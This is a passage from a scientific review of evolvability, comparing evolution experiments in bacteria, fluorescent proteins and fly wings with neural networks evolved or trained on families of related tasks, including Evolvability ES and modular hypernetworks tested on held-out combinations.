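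Each of these observations lasted only four hours, long enough for a few divisions but hardly for a population to adapt by mutation. The cells must therefore have been more tolerant from the start. The 2015 article presents efflux as a way for evolvability to evolve, but in the terms used for the circuits, the cells' advantage is broad tolerance. The experiment doesn't show whether the populations would also have evolved faster under the new stresses, and they had no hypermutators or extra variety that would give a reason to expect it.

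The comparison also can't show that fluctuation was responsible. The control populations lived in plain nutrient broth, so they differed from the others both in how often conditions changed and in whether they faced stress at all. A population kept permanently in salt might have evolved better pumps too. Constant conditions can produce unforeseen abilities. *Multiple Novel Traits without Immediate Benefits Originate in Bacteria Evolving on Single Antibiotics* reports new traits in bacteria that had evolved with only one drug. Karve and Wagner (2022), in *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation*, compared simple and complex antibiotic environments, each at two mutation rates, and found that complexity mattered more. That design separates the effects of complexity and mutation rate, but a complex environment need not have a shared set of recombinable parts.

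### A protein that evolved a new color

Greater evolvability may not require a history of change. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) evolved a single yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli* by repeatedly copying its gene with errors, putting the copies into bacteria and sorting the cells by brightness. For four rounds, four populations were under strong selection for yellow (the brightest 20% or so survived), four were under weak selection (any cell brighter than background survived) and four were under none. In the next four rounds, all of them had to evolve green fluorescence, with only the top 0.01% of cells surviving each round.

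The strongly selected populations were significantly greener than the weakly selected ones in the first two rounds, and the peak of their emitted light moved from yellow to green sooner. They did better even though the weakly selected populations had accumulated more mutations and so had more variety to draw on.

Only two mutations change the color. When selection for green began, neither was more common in the strongly selected populations, and one was rarer. These populations' advantage came from the rest of the gene. Other mutations arise about 412 times as often as these two, and many do some damage, usually by making the protein fold badly. A gene that acquires a color mutation is therefore likely to acquire damage as well. Strong selection for yellow had favored proteins that fold reliably, and these could tolerate the damage.

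The researchers checked this by adding random mutations to the populations before selection for green. The share of variants that were greener than the ancestral protein was 3.8 times as high after strong selection as after weak selection, and 326 times as high as after no selection. The strongly selected populations also contained 1.9 times as much soluble protein as the weakly selected ones. In a follow-up, *Low protein expression enhances phenotypic evolvability by intensifying selection on folding stability*, Karve, Dasmeh and colleagues (2022) studied the evolution of cyan from green. They found that proteins evolved more readily when cells made less of them, because folding defects matter less when a protein is abundant.

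The fluorescent protein result seems to contradict the simulated circuits, where genomes evolved under a fixed goal were more robust and less ready to adapt to other goals. But robustness protected against different mutations in the two cases. A circuit near the center of its neutral network has fewer mutants that do anything new. In the protein, the two color mutations remained available, and robustness kept other mutations from spoiling their effect.

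Variety can still help, as in another experiment that Li and colleagues describe, where fluorescent proteins evolved from yellow to green faster if they had first accumulated hidden mutations. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' result because that experiment compared populations with and without earlier mutations, whereas Zheng and colleagues mutated all their populations and varied only how strictly they selected.

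Green was a new target for these populations, so this is evidence of faster adaptation to an unseen goal. It isn't evidence that a lineage learned from changing goals, since the first goal never changed. The populations also differed before selection for green began. Yellow fluorescence had risen by 92.5% under strong selection and fallen below 5% of its original value without selection. Both colors require a properly folded protein, and improving a shared requirement will help with any goal that has it. A test of whether the structure of changing goals matters would have to alternate selection between colors and compare the result with equally strong selection for one color.

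### The logic available to a bacterial gene

A researcher can mutate a system and record which phenotypes appear, rather than watch it evolve. Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006) did this in *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* for the *lac* genes, which *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. This study and the circuit simulations both came from Uri Alon's laboratory. Two signals control the genes. One reflects the presence of lactose, and the other, a molecule called cAMP, becomes abundant when glucose is scarce. In ordinary *E. coli*, the response lies somewhere between AND, where both signals are necessary, and OR, where either is enough.

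The researchers measured 12 variants with point mutations in the DNA sites where the regulatory proteins bind. A few mutations could turn the response into something close to a pure AND gate, a pure OR gate or a switch that follows only one signal. They found no other kinds of gate.

Mutation reached only a few of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, which may reflect simple chemistry rather than past environments. The lactose signal removes a repressor and cAMP helps an activator, so more of either signal can't lower the genes' activity. Exactly six functions of two inputs have this property: AND, OR, the two that follow a single input, and the two constants. XOR isn't among them, because each signal must raise activity when the other is absent and lower it when the other is present. Mutations that only strengthen or weaken binding would therefore yield AND, OR and single-input responses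 whatever environments the lineage had experienced.

*Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* also reports substantial differences in this response among 21 natural strains and two laboratory strains. These differences depend on the rest of the genome but don't track how closely the strains are related. Connecting them with past environments would require knowing how often lactose and glucose had occurred together in each strain's history and predicting its mutants from that.

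In one case, the environmental pattern is known. According to *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution*, *E. coli* in the mammalian gut repeatedly meets lactose before maltose, and lactose modestly switches on the genes for digesting maltose. Wild strains lose this response in the laboratory, where the sequence no longer occurs. The genome therefore contains information about the order of past environments and loses it when that order no longer occurs, much as simulated lineages lost facilitated variation under a constant goal. But this anticipatory response occurs within a cell's lifetime, so it is plasticity and involves no bias in mutation.

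### Fly wings and the direction of evolution

If past environments shaped the effects of mutation, one might expect mutation to produce variation in the same directions in which species later diverged. In flies, researchers can compare these directions precisely by measuring landmarks on the wing veins of thousands of specimens.

David Houle and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, measured more than 50,000 wings. They compared the variation that new mutations produced in laboratory lines of *Drosophila melanogaster* with the divergence among related species. The two were strongly and positively related, so the aspects of wing shape that mutation altered most had also evolved fastest. In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, Patrick Rohner and David Berger (2023) instead measured bias through small differences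 between the left and right wings of the same fly. Both wings develop from the same genes in nearly the same conditions, so these differences mostly reflect accidents of development. They too were aligned with divergence among species, which loosely fits Parter and colleagues' prediction about random disturbances.

Alignment alone could have several causes, however. Suppose mutation produces four times as much variance in wing length as in the position of one vein, and species also differ four times as much in length. Drift would produce this pattern if neither trait were under selection, because it makes lineages diverge in proportion to the variance that mutation supplies. Houle and colleagues' data count against drift alone as the explanation, since wings evolved far more slowly than the supply of mutations would have allowed.

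The mechanics of wing growth could also make some changes easy and others hard in every species and environment. Or selection may have shaped development so that mutations tend to produce changes in directions that were useful before. Only this last possibility resembles what happened in the circuits, and even then the past selection might have been steady pressure in one direction instead of a changing set of goals with shared parts. A strong correlation can't show which of these explanations is correct, just as identifying the protein that reshapes finch beaks doesn't show how the beak became adjustable.

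The comparison among species has no control lineages with a different history. Researchers could create them by selecting on the front and rear parts of the fly wing. They would select some populations for changing combinations of the two parts, others for one fixed combination, and a third set for unrelated patterns. They would then measure the effects of new mutations in each and select for a combination that none had met. At about two weeks per generation, 100 generations would take roughly four years, a little longer than the *Pseudomonas* experiment, and might well be too few to change how mutations act on a wing.

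## Neural networks evolved or trained on families of related tasks

An experimenter can choose every task that an artificial neural network is evolved or trained on and every task it is tested on, which is hardly possible with living organisms. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights correspond to a genotype, the network's behavior to a phenotype, and a task to a goal.

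A held-out task is one the experimenter keeps out of training. It may recombine components of the training tasks, as new-combination goals do. It may also add a new component, as novel-module goals do, or break the shared structure altogether. Most of the tests described here that hold out tasks use gradient descent, in which a program calculates how to change each weight. Two earlier methods use mutation, which is closer to biology, but their experiments held out no tasks.

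### Selecting a network for the variety of its offspring

Changing goals favor evolvable genomes only indirectly. In *Evolvability ES*, Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019) rewarded a network directly for the variety of behavior among its mutated offspring. Parter and colleagues would call this variability, since the score doesn't depend on whether the behaviors will ever be useful.

The method modifies an evolution strategy (ES), an algorithm that repeats five steps:

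1. Make 10,000 mutants of one central network by adding a small random number to every weight.
2. Let each mutant control a simulated robot, and score what the robot does.
3. Rank the mutants and give each a value r according to its rank.
4. Average the random changes, counting each in proportion to its r, and move the central network in that direction.
5. Discard the mutants and start again.

Standard ES scores each mutant by its fitness, such as the distance it walks forward, and so raises the mutants' average fitness. Evolvability ES uses a measure of behavior B, such as the robot's final position, and raises

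the average of (B − m)²,

where m is the mutants' average behavior. This is the variance of the offspring's behavior. Another version raises the entropy, which is highest when the offspring spread evenly over the possible behaviors. An earlier method had to create and test offspring for every member of a population, then throw them away. Evolvability ES needs no more tests than standard ES, because the same mutants both measure the variety and show how to increase it.

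A network with 74,246 weights controlled a robot that could only run left or right. After selection for variety, about half of the mutants ran left and half ran right. Their average distance was 92% (selecting for variance) or 94% (selecting for entropy) of that traveled by mutants of networks that standard ES had trained to run in one direction. With a four-legged robot, the mutants walked in nearly every direction and covered about 85% (variance) or 83% (entropy) of the standard distance.

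Few of the four-legged robot's mutants ended close to the start, significantly fewer than with the standard network. In the simulated circuits, however, readiness for other goals had made harmful mutations more common. The difference probably comes from how the robot was scored. When the mutants spread out in a ring around the starting point, one that stays near the center adds almost nothing to the variance, so selection works against such failures.

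Gajewski and colleagues also prove that for any two continuous ways of controlling a robot, even two with no parts in common, there is a five-layer network whose random mutants switch between them. Like the circuits that switched between unrelated goals, such a network could return quickly to either behavior without adapting quickly to a new one.

To measure adaptation, the researchers made 40 mutants of a network evolved for variety and kept the one that ran furthest left or right, as requested. They compared this mutant with a network trained by MAML, a gradient-based method that searches for weights from which one or a few learning steps can solve each of several tasks. The MAML network took one such step. Networks from the entropy version of Evolvability ES ran significantly further than the MAML network, and those from the variance version did about as well as MAML. In another test,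 four-legged robots evolved for variety learned to walk in a chosen direction much faster than robots with random weights.

Neither test used a held-out task, because selection had already rewarded running left and right and walking in every direction. Random weights are a weak comparison, since any network that can already walk should have a head start. A network that standard ES had trained to walk the opposite way would have been a closer match to the fixed-goal populations of Parter and colleagues.

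In the circuit simulations, selection acted on a circuit's own fitness, and its possible mutants mattered only after the goal switched. Standard ES scores only the mutants, not the central network, so it favors networks that mutation doesn't harm. Evolvability ES favors networks that mutation changes in many ways. It needs no change of goal, and no lineage has to die out for lack of useful mutants. Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that indirect selection is more biologically plausible. Their results show that a search can find large networks with diverse mutants, but not that a history of changing goals would produce them.

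### Selecting for performance and variety together

Katona, Franks and Walker (2021) start from the idea that lineages become evolvable by learning from past environments. They argue that this requires varied environments that share a general pattern, a genome that can represent the pattern, and an algorithm that finds it. Their paper, *Quality Evolvability ES*, is about the algorithm.

Evolvability ES doesn't help if variety and performance conflict. Katona and colleagues therefore gave each mutant two scores, its fitness and its squared distance from the average behavior. One mutant dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The top group contains the mutants that no other mutant dominates. The algorithm removes these, forms the next group from the rest in the same way, and repeats until it has ranked every mutant. Within a group, it favors mutants whose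 scores are unlike those of their neighbors. The rest is the same as in ES.

Suppose a robot should walk forward and four mutants end at −6, −1, 2 and 5, so that their average position is 0:

| Final position | Squared distance from average | Rank in standard ES | Rank in Evolvability ES | Rank in Quality Evolvability ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 36 | 4 | 1 | Tied for 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
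| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 2 | Tied for 1 |

The mutant at −6 walked the wrong way, but Quality Evolvability ES still ranks it at the top because no other mutant is more unusual.

Katona and colleagues tested a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with at least ten runs for each method and task. When the robots only had to walk forward, the aims of variety and performance were aligned, and the combined method usually fell between the other two. In a harder task, the robot received one of eight directions as an input and had to walk that way. The combined method did slightly better than standard ES with the four-legged robot. With the humanoid it made some progress, while standard ES failed to learn to walk and turn together. In a third task, a U-shaped wall stood in front of the robot, which had to give up some forward distance to get around it. Standard ES got stuck every time, while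 the combined method escaped in every run with the four-legged robot and in most runs with the humanoid.

All eight directions occurred during training, so the directional task didn't test generalization. A network that solves the task is plastic, because it responds to the requested direction without mutating. Katona and colleagues write that it is not yet known whether the evolvability their method produces is useful in other environments.

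### Tasks assembled from hidden modules

Gradient-trained networks have faced a much closer equivalent of the test on new-combination goals. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, generated tasks with a "teacher" network whose weights came from a stock of M modules. Each module is a table of weights. A task selects a few modules, multiplies each by a strength z and adds them:

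W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M.

The teacher uses W to turn inputs into outputs. A "student" network receives examples of these inputs and outputs but no information about which modules produced them.

The modular students were hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network from a short code. For each training task, a student first adjusted the code to fit some examples while its modules stayed fixed, then changed the modules to reduce its error on further examples. In the test, the researchers gave it examples from a held-out combination and let only the code adapt. The code is therefore like the starting gene activities G in the gene networks, and the modules are like the slowly changing interactions B.

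### Why meeting every module is not enough

Schug and colleagues prove that a student network will handle every combination of modules if the training tasks meet two conditions. Every module must occur in at least one task, and no group of modules may occur only in isolation from the rest. The proof assumes unlimited examples within each task, a perfect fit and a student the same size as the teacher, along with some technical conditions.

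In their example with six modules, the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has trained on every module, but it can still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6, because no training task combines any of the first three modules with any of the last three. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 solves the problem.

A smaller case with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose a network has two internal neurons and adds their signals, counting negative signals as zero. For an input of 1, a teacher and a student produce:

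| Modules in the task | Teacher's neurons | Teacher's output | Student's neurons | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Second only | −2 and 2 | 2 | 2 and −2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 and −1 | 5 |

The student has stored the second module with its neurons in the opposite order. This makes no difference when tasks use the modules separately, but the student gives a wrong answer when a task adds them together. A training task with both modules would have exposed the mismatch.

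The number of training tasks can be small. With 100 modules there are 4,950 possible pairs, but a chain of 99 pairs connects all the modules. The theorem requires three tasks per pair, with different strengths, so 297 tasks would be enough in principle.

The circuits' three past goals were also connected by shared subgoals. One combined EQ on x and y with XOR on w and z, another combined XOR on x and y with XOR on w and z, and the third combined XOR on x and y with EQ on w and z. A lineage that had met only XOR with XOR and EQ with EQ would have met the same four subgoals, but in two separate groups. In a gene network, that kind of history would make the states of the two modules perfectly correlated, and selection would probably link the modules.

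### Results on held-out combinations

Schug and colleagues compared the hypernetworks with two students that had no separate modules. One used ANIL, which refits only the last layer for each task, and the other used MAML. Both kinds of hypernetwork were accurate on held-out combinations of familiar modules, but the ANIL and MAML students failed.

The hypernetworks did worse than ANIL and MAML when a held-out task contained a module that had never occurred in training. The circuits, in contrast, had an advantage on novel-module goals. But the circuits could mutate anywhere while they adapted, whereas the hypernetworks could change only the code that combines modules they already had.

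A student trained on tasks with up to K modules also became less accurate when a task combined more than K, even though the modules were familiar. Schug and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the number of modules. Allowing more learning steps in the test only partly helped.

One of the hypernetworks combined modules in the same way as the teacher, which gave it an advantage. Two grid-world tasks were a less favorable test. In one, an agent collected colored objects according to hidden preferences. In the other, it had to find a target object in a maze and perform a certain action on it, and the maze, quadrant, object and action varied. The hypernetworks again did better than ANIL and MAML on new combinations. When the researchers left one of the four quadrants out of training, the hypernetworks lost more accuracy than the other students, as expected if they had succeeded by using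 the shared components.

### Larger networks without built-in modules

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that ordinary networks could also succeed. They used the same kind of teacher but gave the student a description of each task. They varied the number of modules, the size of the network and the share of tasks held out, which ranged from 12.5% to 99% in the main tests.

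Performance on held-out combinations improved with more tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the score was between 0.95 and 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. This held whether the description was a list of modules, a sentence, a set of examples or a scrambled code. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

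Redhardt and colleagues explain this by the enormous capacity a network would need to memorize every combination separately, since there are 906,192 ways to choose six modules from 32. They prove that a network can approximate the general rule with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network.

These results contradict the failure of ANIL and MAML less directly than they seem to, because the ANIL and MAML students had to infer each task from limited examples, while the students of Redhardt and colleagues received a description of the task and could draw unlimited new training data. The studies disagree about network size. Schug and colleagues found that a somewhat larger student learned better but a much larger one generalized worse. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks kept improving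 if they had enough data, which is closer to Frank's expectation from double descent.

By the same reasoning, a circuit genome with room for far more than 12 gates might be under little selection pressure to reuse parts unless it evolved under many more than three goals.

### Coverage compared with variety, architecture and scale

Training on more varied tasks doesn't guarantee success on new combinations. In the grid world with hidden preferences, Schug and colleagues trained some agents on preferences that occurred only within separate clusters. These agents saw about as many combinations as agents whose training connected the clusters, but their error on held-out combinations was noticeably higher.

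Redhardt and colleagues got the same result with ordinary networks. Leaving out a module or separating the modules into groups harmed generalization. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare did. A network can memorize a rare module's few appearances without learning how the module combines with others.

Experiments on images suggest the same. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of concept combinations included in training. They attribute compositional generalization to the diversity of the data rather than its amount, and report that covering more combinations led networks to represent concepts as separate components that are added together.

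The share of combinations used in training isn't a sufficient measure of coverage either. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The researchers trained it on a third of the possible commands and tested it on the rest, which recombined the same words.

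| Vocabulary (verbs, adjectives, nouns) | Possible commands | Commands in training | Training commands per verb, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5 | 180 | 60 | 10 |
| 5, 5, 3 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 48 | 16 | 4 |

The robot's success on commands it had not learned fell from 85.1% with the largest vocabulary to 29% with the smallest. With a smaller vocabulary, each word also appeared in fewer commands, so the experiment can't show whether the robot needed training on each word in enough different commands or needed a larger vocabulary for some other reason.

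In the teacher experiments, the training tasks had to cover every module for networks to succeed reliably, but this wasn't enough for ANIL and MAML, which failed even with full coverage. Architecture made a large difference when data were limited. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, needed fewer training tasks than the simpler networks in their main tests. Transformers may be partly modular themselves. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input can be written as a hypernetwork.

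Modules can also come from training. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), noise that depends on neurons' activity made networks modular when the task was modular, much as connection costs do in other simulations. Networks whose initial layers were modular from the start could extrapolate far beyond partial training data, and did so better than unconstrained networks. The researchers suggest that evolution discovers the modular structure of problems over many generations and builds it into development, so that individuals can learn faster. The simulations fit this idea but don't test it, because none of them evolved such a developmental program.

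Scale has had mixed results outside the teacher experiments. *-CFQ* (2020) tested models that translate questions into database queries and found that more training data helped, but new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues on a similar task. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, larger language models usually did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When the models instead received examples in the prompt, they improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better. These models are now old, but Redhardt and colleagues also list later studies in which the gap didn't close as models grew. They titled the first version of their own paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization* in July 2025, and by October had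 changed "leads" to "can lead".

Good coverage and enough scale together therefore predict success better than either does alone. Experimenters can show this clearly only with artificial tasks, where they know the modules. With ordinary text or images, it is hard to tell which components a training set contains or whether a test combination is new.

None of these comparisons included a control with unrelated tasks, like the random goals Parter and colleagues used. They show when networks can handle new combinations of familiar components, but not whether training also made the networks quicker to learn in general.

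### What carries over from gradient steps to mutations

Gradient training gives no direct evidence about mutation, because mutations are random rather than calculated to reduce error. The networks of Redhardt and colleagues also didn't have to adapt to a held-out task, because they received its description as an input. Their success is more like that of a plastic embryo developing correctly from a new starting row.

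The conditions on coverage apply in part to evolved networks. If two solutions fit all the past tasks equally well and differ only on a new combination, past performance does not favor the right one under either gradient descent or selection. A lineage could still adapt after the new goal arrived, but its history would not reliably give it a head start. The successes of networks trained by gradient descent carry over less well, because they may depend on that method's preference for simple solutions, which mutation may lack.

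In a small direct test of the difference, Gajewski and colleagues applied random mutations to networks that MAML had prepared to learn quickly by gradient steps. The mutants traveled shorter distances and ended in less varied places than mutants of networks evolved for variety, and smaller mutations gave similar results. So although the MAML networks were a short gradient step from several good solutions, their mutants were less useful than those of the evolved networks.
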